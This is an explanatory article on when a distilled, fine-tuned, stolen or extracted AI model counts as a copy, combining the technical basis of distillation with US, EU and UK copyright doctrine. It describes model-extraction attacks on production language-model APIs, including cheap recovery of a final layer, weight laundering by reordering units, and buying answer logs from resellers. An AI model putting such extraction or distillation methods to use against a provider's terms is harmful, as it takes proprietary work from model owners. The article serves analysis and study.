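# When a distilled or extracted AI model counts as a copy

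## What does it mean to copy an AI model?

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that applies them to whatever the user types. Copying a model can mean duplicating the file that holds the numbers. A developer can also derive one model from another less directly, by taking the numbers and altering them with further training, or by training a second model on the answers the first one produces. Developers call the second method distillation. It is routine in the industry, but it became a political dispute in 2026 after the US company Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms.

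Whether a distilled or extracted model is a copy of the original is partly a legal question and partly a technical one. Copyright, trade secret, contract and competition law each have tests for wrongful taking, most of which predate these models. No court is known to have ruled on whether distilling a model through a public interface makes a copy. Engineers test for copying by comparing the two models' weights or outputs. Both kinds of test depend on what in a model can be copied.

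### Weights, training and access

The numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

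The computation passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

A model's weights typically start out random, and training then sets them without anyone choosing their individual values. The training program feeds the model a piece of text and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. The usual measure of error, or loss, is cross-entropy, which in this case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The program then nudges every weight in the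 direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text to the API and gets text back, but never receives the weights. Some APIs have also returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

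### Distillation, then and now

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace a model too slow and costly to offer to many users with a small one that worked nearly as well. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that this was possible. The large model is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student.

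Their main idea was that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A label that reads "BMW" contains none of this. The teacher's probabilities do, except that the small ones are often so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature, τ. If the teacher's logit for class *i* is $v_i$, its softened probability is

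$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher τ spreads the probability more evenly. The student's own softened probabilities, $q_i$, come from its logits in the same way. Training then minimises a weighted average of two losses:

$$L = \alpha\,\tau^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(-\ln q^{*}_{c}\big)$$

The first term measures how far the student is from the teacher. The second is the ordinary loss on the correct answer *c*, where $q^{*}_{c}$ is the student's probability for it at temperature 1. The factor τ² compensates for softening, which shrinks the first term's influence on the student's weights by about that much. The best results generally came from giving the second term considerably less weight.

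Suppose the teacher's logits for the BMW picture are 6 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot", and the temperature is 2. The last column below gives the sum in the first term, before multiplying by τ².

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot | Loss against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, τ = 1 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | |
| Teacher, τ = 2 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | |
| Student early in training, τ = 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
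| Student later, τ = 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The student gives "BMW" the same probability in both rows, so its loss against the label alone would be 0.36 in each. Against the teacher's probabilities, the later row has the lower loss because it ranks the wrong answers in the same order as the teacher. This loss reaches its minimum of 0.52 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

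Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number, its built-in bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

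The meaning of "distillation" has since widened. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes how it now also covers training a model on a stronger model's written replies to prompts, or using the stronger model to grade the other's work. Manning's textbook chapter, *Distilling reasoning models for efficient reasoning*, separates "soft" from "hard" distillation. These terms usually refer to training on the teacher's probabilities and training on its finished text, respectively. In hard distillation, the training loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy, with the teacher's token in place of the correct one. Each token carries less information than a full set of probabilities, though enough answers make up some of the difference. An outsider can do hard distillation because it needs only text.

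It can be hard to say how much a student model derives from its teacher. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a researcher who builds open models, describes a developer who uses a GPT model to generate data and trains a small model on it to turn PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs the small model over many documents and trains a third model, often from scratch, on the results. Whether the third model is distilled from GPT depends on how far down the chain one is willing to use the word, so more facts about the pipeline would not settle the question. The word also does not imply wrongdoing, since leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's own post notes.

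### Other ways to get a model from a model

Weight theft requires no training. An insider or intruder who takes the weights file immediately has the whole model.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. Every weight may shift a little, but the new model starts from the weights of the old one, which is called its base model. Most fine-tuning is lawful and open. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. It also notes that the field where developers name their base model is optional and that nobody verifies it.

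Trying to work out a model's weights from the outside falls between theft and distillation. Security researchers use "model extraction" or "model stealing" for any attempt to recover a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes distillation through an API in its definition. Sokhansanj objects to calling such distillation theft, because the distiller never breaks in and the model stays a black box. The objection is fair as far as the weights go, and the record of parameter extraction supports it.

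The best-known result is from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They also learned the width of several models, or how many numbers pass from one layer to the next. No one had previously extracted precise information about a deployed language model. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the widths, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or raise its cost.

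This was far from a whole model. The final layer is a small share of the weights, and the share shrinks as models grow. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, one of the open models on which the team tested its method, that layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or just under 2%. In LLaMA 65B the figure is 0.4%. The team didn't recover even this layer exactly. They got the true table of weights multiplied by an unknown square table, which for ada has about a million entries, and they proved that queries alone cannot determine the layer exactly. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering the layers further in. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still judged complete recovery impractical for billion-parameter models. *Extraction meets Distillation*, published in October 2026, relies at several stages of the extraction on information that no ordinary customer has, including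 some of the true weights. So anyone who holds a large model's weights almost certainly got them from a file.

### Three senses of "copy"

In the strictest sense, a copy of a model has the same weights as the original. Anyone with both files can easily check this, but the definition is too strict to be of much use alone, because a model would no longer count as a copy if one weight were changed in the last decimal place.

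A deeper problem with defining a copy as a model with identical weights is that the units inside a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the file but not what the model computes. A single layer of ten units allows 3,628,800 orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) adds that, for a common type of unit, multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number and dividing the outgoing ones by the same number also leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The paper concludes that nobody who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can recover its exact weights. The best anyone can do is find one of the many models that behave identically.

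A second sense of copying is descent, or lineage. A model descends from another if its weights began as the other's weights, even if every one of them has since changed.

The third sense is sameness of behaviour, and Jagielski and colleagues defined degrees of it. Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Fidelity is a weaker standard, the probability that the two agree on an input drawn from some chosen set. Task accuracy is weaker still, since it measures only how often the second model is right. The difference between fidelity and accuracy matters because shared mistakes, unlike shared correct answers, suggest a connection between the models. If a teacher and a student each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, they have the same accuracy, but they may agree on all 100 questions or on as few as 80, depending on whether they make the same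 mistakes.

Full equivalence is an impractical test. Jagielski and colleagues showed that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, any claim that two models behave alike therefore rests on a sample of inputs that somebody has to choose.

### Six suspects

Six imaginary models show how a model can be a copy in one sense but not in another. Each is suspected of being a copy of T, a teacher model whose owner keeps its weights private and sells access through an interface.

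| Suspect | Where it came from | Same numbers as T? | Descends from T's weights? | Behaves like T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T's stolen file | Yes | Yes | Identically |
| B | A after fine-tuning | Close, but no longer equal | Yes | Largely, except where fine-tuning changed it |
| C | A with its internal units reordered | Not position by position | Yes | Identically, up to rounding |
| D | A different base model, trained on answers that its developer bought from T | No | No | Partly |
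| E | Like D, but the developer got T's answers from a third party | No | No | Partly |
| F | Independent training, with no use of T | No | No | About the same scores |

C is a stolen model that the thief has disguised. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) calls this laundering, and the disguised models in its experiments gave outputs within one ten-thousandth of the originals'. A naive comparison of C's file with the original's would not identify C as a copy, even though C has not been trained at all since the theft.

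D has none of T's weights. T influenced it through text, and that influence may be large or small. Jagielski and colleagues argued, from theory and from experiments on image classifiers, that training on a model's outputs can match the model's accuracy but is poorly suited to reproducing its behavior on every input. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which proposes a method for proving ownership of image generators, is about stolen weights that someone has since modified, and treats distillation as a boundary case.

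E differs from D only in that D's developer opened an account with T's owner and accepted the terms, while E's developer did neither. The case is realistic. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes resellers who give customers in China cheap access to American models and sell the logs of requests and responses to Chinese model makers. If the developers of D and E started from the same base model and used the same answers and settings, the two models could have identical weights, and no examination of them would tell them apart. The law might still treat them differently. Lee, in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, writes that the legal stakes depend on how the developer got access to the teacher and what limits governed that access.

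F is not a copy, and any sound test has to recognize that. This is hard because models trained separately on similar data end up alike in many ways. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a model with the original's data and settings. The two models agreed at most 93.4% of the time, because training involves chance. Someone claiming that F is a copy could cite the high agreement, while F's developer could cite the remaining disagreement. Hinton and colleagues found the same effect in 2015, when they trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting weights. The models differed enough that averaging their predictions raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%.

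## What happens when copyright's similarity test for software is applied to two models?

F, the independently trained suspect, could answer every question exactly as T does and still not infringe any copyright in T. To win in a US court, the owner of a valid copyright must prove two things. The first is that the defendant drew on the work, which lawyers call copying in fact. The second, usually called substantial similarity, is that the defendant took enough of the work's protected parts for the copying to be unlawful. No court is known to have applied the substantial similarity requirement to two AI models, so any answer about T and its suspects is a prediction from cases about ordinary software.

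### Copying in fact

Defendants occasionally admit to copying. More often, as Asay (2022) explains in *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, the plaintiff proves copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features suggesting that one came from the other. If two people independently create the same work, neither infringes the other's copyright, and each can own the copyright in their own version.

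T's owner might find access easy to prove against D's developer, who had an account, and harder to prove against E's, who got T's answers from a third party. Shared features can be evidence of copying even if copyright does not protect them. In *The Gates Rubber Co. v. Bando Chemical Industries Ltd* (1993), a competitor of Gates, a maker of industrial belts, had hired away a Gates employee. The employee wrote the competitor a program for choosing the right belt, and its mathematical constants closely resembled those in Gates's own program. Judge Ebel's opinion for the appeals court held that copyright did not protect the constants, but that their similarity was still evidence of copying. By the same reasoning, an odd mistake that appears in both T and D could help to prove that D learned from T without helping to prove substantial similarity.

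Most of the dispute is likely to be about substantial similarity. Asay's team read a random sample of 1,005 court opinions from 1978 to 2020, roughly a third of those available. Courts spent little time on copying in fact, and plaintiffs overwhelmingly won on it. Defendants overwhelmingly won when the court discussed the limits of what copyright protects, while plaintiffs won about as often when it did not. Asay notes that this may be partly because the limits come up in cases that defendants would win anyway. The limits would certainly come up in a case about models, since at least one applies to nearly every part of a model.

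### From Whelan to Altai

The main limit is the idea-expression distinction. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection, however the author describes them. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a Supreme Court case about a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included blank ledger forms. The author's copyright covered his explanation but not the system. The forms were also excluded, because nobody could use the system without forms much like them.

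This distinction is awkward to apply to software, which is text written to do something. Courts settled fairly early that copyright protects the code itself as a literary work. The harder cases involve a competitor who writes new code with the same structure, much as a novelist might borrow a plot but no sentences. The first federal appeals decision on the question, *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), concerned a program for running a dental laboratory. The court treated the program's purpose as its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Since such a program can be organised in many ways, the court held that copyright protected the structure the plaintiff had chosen.

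If courts still followed *Whelan*, distillation would be legally risky. T's purpose is something like answering questions and carrying out tasks in text. There are many ways to build a model that does this, so T's architecture would count as expression, and T's owner could argue that the particular way T answers is expression too.

Judge Walker's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (1992) rejected *Whelan*, and other appeals courts later adopted the test it set out. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests for different operating systems. A programmer who left for Altai secretly took the source code and used it to write about 30% of a similar component called OSCAR. When Altai found out, it had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts. Altai accepted liability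 of $364,444 for the first version, so the appeal was about whether the rewritten version, which shared almost no code with ADAPTER, was still too similar in structure.

Walker's court had two main objections to *Whelan*. First, a program consists of many subroutines, each with its own purpose, so it makes little sense to say that the whole program contains only one idea. Second, *Whelan* had relied on the need to reward programmers for their most valuable work, which is often in the structure, but the Supreme Court had since held in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not earn copyright. The same objection would apply to a laboratory that claimed copyright in a model because it had spent a billion dollars on training.

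The court replaced *Whelan*'s rule with a procedure in three steps, now known as abstraction-filtration-comparison:

1. **Abstraction.** The court takes the plaintiff's program apart into levels, from the code at the bottom to the overall purpose at the top. Judge Learned Hand had devised this method in 1930 for a dispute over a play.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, the court removes whatever copyright does not protect. Besides ideas and methods, this includes anything that efficiency or outside constraints dictated, and anything from the public domain.
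3. **Comparison.** The court compares whatever is left with the defendant's program, and considers how important the copied parts are to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

Efficiency matters because of the merger doctrine. If an idea can be expressed well in only one or a few ways, protecting the expression would in effect give its author the idea too. Walker added that two programmers working separately may well arrive at the same efficient design, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

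The court found that copyright protected little of ADAPTER's structure. The list of services that both programs requested depended on the operating system, and the organisation charts were too simple and obvious to protect. A few parameter lists and macros, which are instructions that trigger a longer sequence of operations, resembled protected ones but were too minor to establish infringement. Altai therefore won the copyright claim over its rewritten version, although the court sent a separate trade secret claim back for a new decision.

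### The levels of a model

Ebel adopted the same test in *Gates Rubber* and suggested six levels for a typical program: main purpose, overall structure, modules, algorithms and data structures, source code, and object code (the ones and zeros that the machine runs). He warned that these would not fit every program. They fit a model only near the top and in its ordinary code. A workable list for T might have seven levels:

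| Level | In T's case | Likely result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering questions and doing tasks in text | Drops out as an idea |
| Architecture | Number, size and arrangement of the layers | Mostly drops out |
| Training recipe | Choice of data, methods and settings | Mostly drops out as a process |
| Code | Programs that train and run the model | Mostly survives |
| Weights | Billions of numbers set by training | Disputed |
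| Behaviour | How T tends to respond to any given input | Drops out as function |
| Outputs | Particular texts that T has produced | Mostly drop out for lack of a human author |

According to Ebel, a program's purpose is always an unprotected idea. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose US chapter is by the law firm Sidley Austin, treats a model's architecture, or overall design, as an idea that copyright probably does not cover either, although the code and diagrams that describe it may be protected. Altai's second step would also remove much of the architecture because it is standard in the industry or follows from what runs well on the available chips.

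The training recipe is a process, which copyright does not protect. Its written instructions are protected as text, and the dataset may have a narrow copyright if the selection of training data is original. But the finished model contains neither the instructions nor the dataset in its original form, and a distiller never sees either.

The strongest claim T's owner has is to the code, though it is usually the least useful. A distiller never receives the code and would have no reason to want it. Even a thief might not need it. *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, notes that other software can run the same weights if it follows the same architecture. The thief can therefore take only the weights file and write a new program to run it.

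Behaviour is the level that matters most for distillation, and at that level the software cases favour the distiller. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a US court held that even the menus of a spreadsheet program were an unprotected method of operation. The article argues that a model's way of working through a problem looks much more like a method of operation than like a novel.

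T's owner could reply that D, though it has none of T's numbers, has taken what they express, much as someone can take a novel's plot without its words. But a plot is part of what the novelist wrote for readers to enjoy, whereas a program's behaviour is what it does. *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, fought in European and US courts, raised a very similar question. World Programming built a system that ran programs written for SAS's statistical software and produced matching results, without copying any of SAS's code. The EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, and the British courts then found no infringement of copyright in the software. SAS also lost its copyright claim in Texas, for a different reason. It won about $79 million in North Carolina, but on claims that World Programming had obtained its licence by fraud and engaged in unfair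 trade practices.

Some of T's behaviour, such as its sense of humour or manner of speaking, is not obviously functional. A laboratory may spend months developing these traits, and a student trained on T's answers may pick them up. But copyright does not protect style either, so a distiller who copied T's manner but none of its actual jokes would probably not infringe.

### Does anyone own the weights?

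The result for a stolen or fine-tuned model depends on the one disputed level in the table. According to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights as of mid-2026.

The first difficulty is authorship, because US copyright law protects only what a human being created. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image that he said a machine had made autonomously. He lost in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the case ended in 2026 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The US Copyright Office has also concluded that even a very detailed prompt does not make the user the author of an AI system's output, because the model still determines much of the expression. A training team arguably has even less control over any single weight, since nobody on the team could explain why a given number is 0.031 and not 0.027. Chambers concludes that weights are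 unlikely to qualify for copyright.

The second difficulty is function. Wolters Kluwer argues that each weight is a simple instruction that can take only one form, so its expression merges with its function. It also lists several scholars who reject copyright in models.

The constants in *Gates Rubber* are the nearest thing to weights in the older software cases. Gates had spent thousands of hours on tests, and its engineers had used their judgement to choose the figure that best represented the results, but the court still called the constants facts that Gates had discovered. This gives only limited support to the case against protecting weights, because Gates's constants described how much load a belt can carry at a given speed, which was true before anyone measured it. Weights do not describe anything so definite. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models on the same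 task, and all ten had different weights, with no single correct set to discover.

*Copyright-Related Legal Considerations for Large Language Model Weights* (Chang, 2025), a master's thesis from Taiwan, argues that weights are original expression and should count as literary works in the United States. The Copyright Act's definitions give this some support. Literary works include those expressed in numbers, and a computer program is defined as instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result. Object code qualifies as a literary work even though a compiler produces it and hardly anyone can read it.

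Many human decisions also shape a set of weights. Developers choose the data, write sample answers, look at how the model responds and train it again if they dislike the result. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because of the photographer's choices about pose, costume and light, even though a photographer does not decide the shade of each grain of film. As for merger, it is hard to say that there was only one way to write T, because an enormous number of different weight files can do exactly the same job, as the shuffled model C shows.

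The problem with this last argument is where the variety comes from. Weights differ between training runs mainly because of chance, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Developers mostly control what the model can do, which is functional. To claim copyright in the weights, a laboratory would have to find something in them that is both a human choice and not functional. Deliberate work on a model's personality seems the best candidate, particularly if employees wrote the sample dialogues themselves. Those employees would certainly have authored the dialogues, but it is much less clear that they would also have authored the seven billion weights that changed slightly when the model was trained on them. Under current US law the case against protection looks stronger, but a sympathetic court would have enough grounds to rule the other way.

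Chang also argues that weights are not a derivative work of the training data, because the two are not substantially similar, but that fine-tuned weights can be a derivative work of the weights they started from. If she is right, the owner of a base model could control fine-tuned versions through copyright as well as through its licence.

### Europe and Britain

The EU has a separate right for databases, which does not require an author. EU companies and individuals who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of those contents. An American laboratory would not qualify.

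A database must consist of independent items that users can retrieve one by one. Wolters Kluwer argues that weights may pass this test, since the Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map. The comparison is not very convincing, because a single weight means something only in combination with the others, while the position of one church on a map is informative by itself.

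The investment requirement is a bigger obstacle, as the post acknowledges. The Court of Justice counts money spent on finding and collecting existing material but excludes money spent on creating it, and training appears to create the weights. The post suggests that the weights may be existing information in a new form, or that numbers exist before anyone uses them. The second suggestion is too broad, since it would mean that nobody has ever created any data. The first is more plausible, because training does in some sense organise what is in the training data. If a court accepted the first suggestion, the right would cover copying the weights file and probably fine-tuned versions that kept a substantial part of it. It would not obviously cover a student model trained only on the original model's answers.

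British law is more favourable to laboratories on authorship. The 1988 copyright statute covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A company that organised a training run fits that description well. It would still have to show that the weights are an original literary work. British courts usually require the author's own intellectual creation, which is an odd test to apply to a work with no human author. Even if the company succeeded, copyright would protect the weights but not the functions they perform, so it would help much more against someone who stole the weights than against someone who distilled the model.

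### Who owns the answers?

A distiller copies the text of T's answers word for word into the student's training set. In his *Altai* opinion, Walker set aside the images that programs display on a screen, because they are products of programs and may have copyrights of their own. His reasoning suggests that T's answers are also separate works. Their owner, if they had one, could object to the copying without proving anything about the two models.

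In the United States, AI outputs mostly have no copyright owner. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, a 2025 law firm analysis by Hulse, Newby and colleagues, concludes that copyright is unlikely to give meaningful protection against distillation, partly because AI outputs without enough human expression are generally not copyrightable.

Outputs can contain human expression, but it seldom belongs to T's owner. If a user pastes in a story and asks for corrections, the surviving expression is the user's, and in a distillation campaign the user is the distiller. If T recites a memorized newspaper article, the newspaper has the claim. T's owner would have a claim if T repeated text that the owner's staff wrote, such as long hidden instructions or sample answers, but only over those passages.

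Laboratories' terms of service weaken the claim further. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally assigned any rights they hold in the outputs to the customer, while forbidding the customer to use the outputs to build a competing model. If the assignment depends on following the terms, a distiller who breaks them might not receive those rights. But that helps the laboratory only if it had rights in the outputs to begin with. The ban on competing models is a promise between the customer and the laboratory, so breaking it is a matter for contract law.

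### Running the comparison

The two possible answers about weights lead to very different results for the six suspects.

| Suspect | What its developer copied | If copyright protects T's weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen file | All the weights | Infringes | Does not infringe |
| B: A after fine-tuning | All the weights, then changed them | Very probably infringes | Does not infringe |
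| C: A with units reordered | All the weights, then shuffled them | Infringes | Does not infringe |
| D: trained on T's answers | Text only | Probably does not infringe | Does not infringe |
| E: trained on T's answers from a third party | Text only | Probably does not infringe | Does not infringe |
| F: independent | Nothing | Does not infringe | Does not infringe |

Suppose first that the weights have full protection. A clearly infringes because it is an exact copy. B is almost as clear. Fine-tuning changes the numbers, but courts have long refused to let a copier escape liability through what Hand called "immaterial variations", and the owner also has the exclusive right to make derivative works. C's file looks different from T's, but its maker had to copy T's file before shuffling it, and that first copy infringes whatever happened to it afterwards.

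The test treats D, which was distilled, differently from a stolen model. D's weights came from another base model, so they are not a literal copy of T's. A distilled model may well have a different architecture from its teacher, and if D's architecture does resemble T's, filtration removes the resemblance. Hulse and colleagues consider it uncertain whether a student retains enough expressive similarity to its teacher for copyright to apply. D clearly shares only behaviour with T, and the *SAS* litigation suggests that this is not enough.

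The answer for E is the same as for D. Copyright infringement does not depend on the defendant's intentions or on any agreement with the owner, so who opened the account does not matter. This helps a plaintiff only if they can prove infringement.

If copyright does not protect the weights, all six suspects get the same result. The thief who copied the whole file but none of T's code is as safe from a copyright claim as the developer who never used T. This outcome is odd but has precedent. Copyright did not let Gates stop its competitor from using its constants, but the same court upheld the finding that some of them were valuable trade secrets.

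### Thin protection

Copyright protection can also be partial. Under *Feist*, an original selection or arrangement of unprotected facts can be copyrighted, though the facts themselves cannot. Lawyers call this protection thin. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a case about glass jellyfish sculptures, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states explained that a thin copyright prevents only virtually identical copying.

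Chambers suggests that a collection of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of content, might qualify for a thin copyright if someone selected or arranged them in an original way. If a court treated weights the same way, A would still infringe. B would be harder to judge because the law has no settled way to choose between measures of similarity. If fine-tuning changed each of T's weights by a tenth of one percent, B's developer could say that none of the several billion numbers is the same, T's owner could say that the two files are 99.9% alike, and they would both be right.

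The result for C would be even stranger, because if copyright protects only the arrangement, reordering the units changes the protected part even though C gives the same answers as T. The owner would have to persuade the court that "arrangement" means the pattern of connections between units, which shuffling preserves, and not their order in the file. Suing over the first copy would be simpler. No version of the standard would cover D and E.

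### The plaintiff's burden

T's owner may also have to prove which elements of T are protected by copyright. In the Federal Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), the appeal from the Texas case, SAS had registered its copyrights, which created a presumption in its favour. World Programming produced evidence that much of the material was unprotected, for instance because it came from an earlier version of the software that was in the public domain. The court held that SAS then had to identify the specific elements it still claimed and show that copyright covered them.

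SAS did not do this. It argued that its software was creative, and its expert compared the two products without filtering anything out. The court held that a plaintiff cannot just declare elements protectable "because they are creative or because other choices exist", and upheld the dismissal. The holding on other choices weakens the argument from the variety of possible weights, because T's owner could prove that a billion other files would have worked equally well and still not have shown that this one contains protected expression.

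The owner of T might struggle even earlier, because the Copyright Office registers only human authorship and requires applicants to disclose any substantial AI-generated content. The defendant could point out that the architecture was published and the training was automatic, then ask which weights a person wrote.

Other courts may be more generous to copyright owners. The Federal Circuit was applying the law of the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Crouch (2023), in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*, calls the decision controversial and reports that Judge Newman, in dissent, described the majority's approach as a "far-reaching change".

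### Does the method suit a model?

Even for ordinary software, the procedure leaves a lot to judgement. Butler (1992) complained in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* that *Altai* failed to establish a coherent doctrine. Models add a more basic problem, because the procedure depends on how programmers write software. Walker told courts to retrace the designer's steps in reverse, from the code up to the purpose. This works because programmers divide a large job into smaller ones and write a piece of code for each. A court can take one of these pieces, find out what it is for and decide whether the programmer had any real choice in how to write it.

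Nobody divided up T's weights in this way. The layers are separate parts, but training determined what happens inside them, and a single weight may play a small role in thousands of unrelated answers. Even the constants in *Gates Rubber* were easier to analyse, because an engineer could say what each one meant. Researchers have linked some patterns inside language models to recognisable concepts, and an expert witness might one day use such work to describe levels between the weights and the behaviour. But once the expert had described a pattern as detecting legal language, for example, the court would probably filter it out as a function.

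Filtration therefore tends to remove either all of the weights or none of them. A single weight is just a number, so a court that filters the file item by item will have nothing left to compare. A court that wants to protect the weights has to treat the file as a single work. There is some authority for looking at the whole. Ebel recommended comparing entire programs first, since this may reveal a pattern of copying that the parts don't show. But he meant this as a way to establish copying in fact, and he still required a comparison of the protected elements afterwards.

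Walker foresaw that the procedure might not fit every technology, and left trial courts free to use "a modified version". The obvious modification for models would be to decide once whether a set of weights is a protected work, and then ask whether the defendant's weights started out as the plaintiff's. Under that rule, A, B and C would infringe, and D, E and F would not. The rule is workable, but it keeps very little of the software test, because the result depends almost entirely on where the defendant's weights came from.

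## Is learning only from a model's answers like a clean room?

A distiller who has seen only T's answers can argue that nobody can copy code or weights they never had. Software companies have long prepared the same defence by keeping the people who write a new program away from the old program's code, a practice called clean-room design. The comparison helps a distiller against a claim over T's weights, but not against a claim over the answers, which are text that the distiller copies in full.

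### How a clean room works

The best-known clean room produced a replacement for the BIOS of IBM's first personal computer. The BIOS was the built-in program that started the machine and let other software use its keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had bought the processor and the operating system from outside suppliers, so a rival with its own BIOS could sell a computer that ran the same programs. Willison (2026) recalls in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that in 1982 one team of Compaq engineers took the BIOS apart and wrote a specification, and another team wrote a new BIOS from that specification alone.

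The specification has to describe what the program does without revealing how its code does it. An entry for the IBM BIOS might say that when a program puts the number 2 in a certain register and calls interrupt 19, the BIOS must read data from a disk into memory and report whether it succeeded. Existing software relied on this, so any replacement had to do the same, but a programmer could write the code for it in many ways. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the second team must include nobody who has ever seen the original code, and that the teams should document the process as they go. Compaq had to choose its second team carefully, because IBM had printed the BIOS code in a technical manual.

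The records are meant to prove independent creation, which defeats a claim of copying. If the new BIOS contains a routine much like one of IBM's, the records show that its author could not have taken it from IBM. A defendant can also win without a clean room, since copyright law does not require one.

*NEC v. Intel* (1989) is the clearest example. Intel accused NEC, a Japanese chip maker, of copying its microcode, the instructions inside a processor that carry out each command in smaller steps. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode before he wrote his own, so NEC could not say that he had worked in a clean room. It set one up for the lawsuit instead. An outside engineer wrote fresh microcode for the same job without seeing Intel's, and his version resembled Intel's in many of the places where NEC's did. The judge concluded that the hardware and the task explained the similarities,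 and held that NEC had not infringed. (Intel had also forfeited its copyright, for an unrelated reason.)

A developer accused of distilling T could similarly take the same base model, train it on comparable data that contained none of T's answers, and see whether the suspicious traits turned up anyway. The two sides would probably argue about what counted as comparable.

### Looking inside, and looking from outside

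US courts have also excused defendants who copied the original code while they studied it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade bought a Sega console and some game cartridges. To find out what a game needed to run on the console, it converted the cartridges' machine code back into readable form, which meant copying Sega's code. The federal appeals court for California held that such copying infringes even if the final product contains none of the code, unless it is fair use. Fair use is a US defence that depends mainly on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Accolade's copying qualified because the company had a legitimate reason to want access to the functional parts of the code and no other way to get it.

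The same court went further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold software that played PlayStation games on a Mac. Its engineers repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS while writing their own, without separating those who studied the code from those who wrote the replacement. The finished product contained no Sony code, and the court held that the copying was fair use even though the product competed with Sony's console.

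World Programming, the company that SAS sued in Europe and the US, did not need this defence in Europe because it never had SAS's source code. It bought licences for SAS's software, ran it and watched what it did. In case C-406/10 (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a licensee may observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, and that the licence cannot take this right away. The licensee must perform only acts the licence covers, such as loading and running the program, and must not infringe the owner's copyright.

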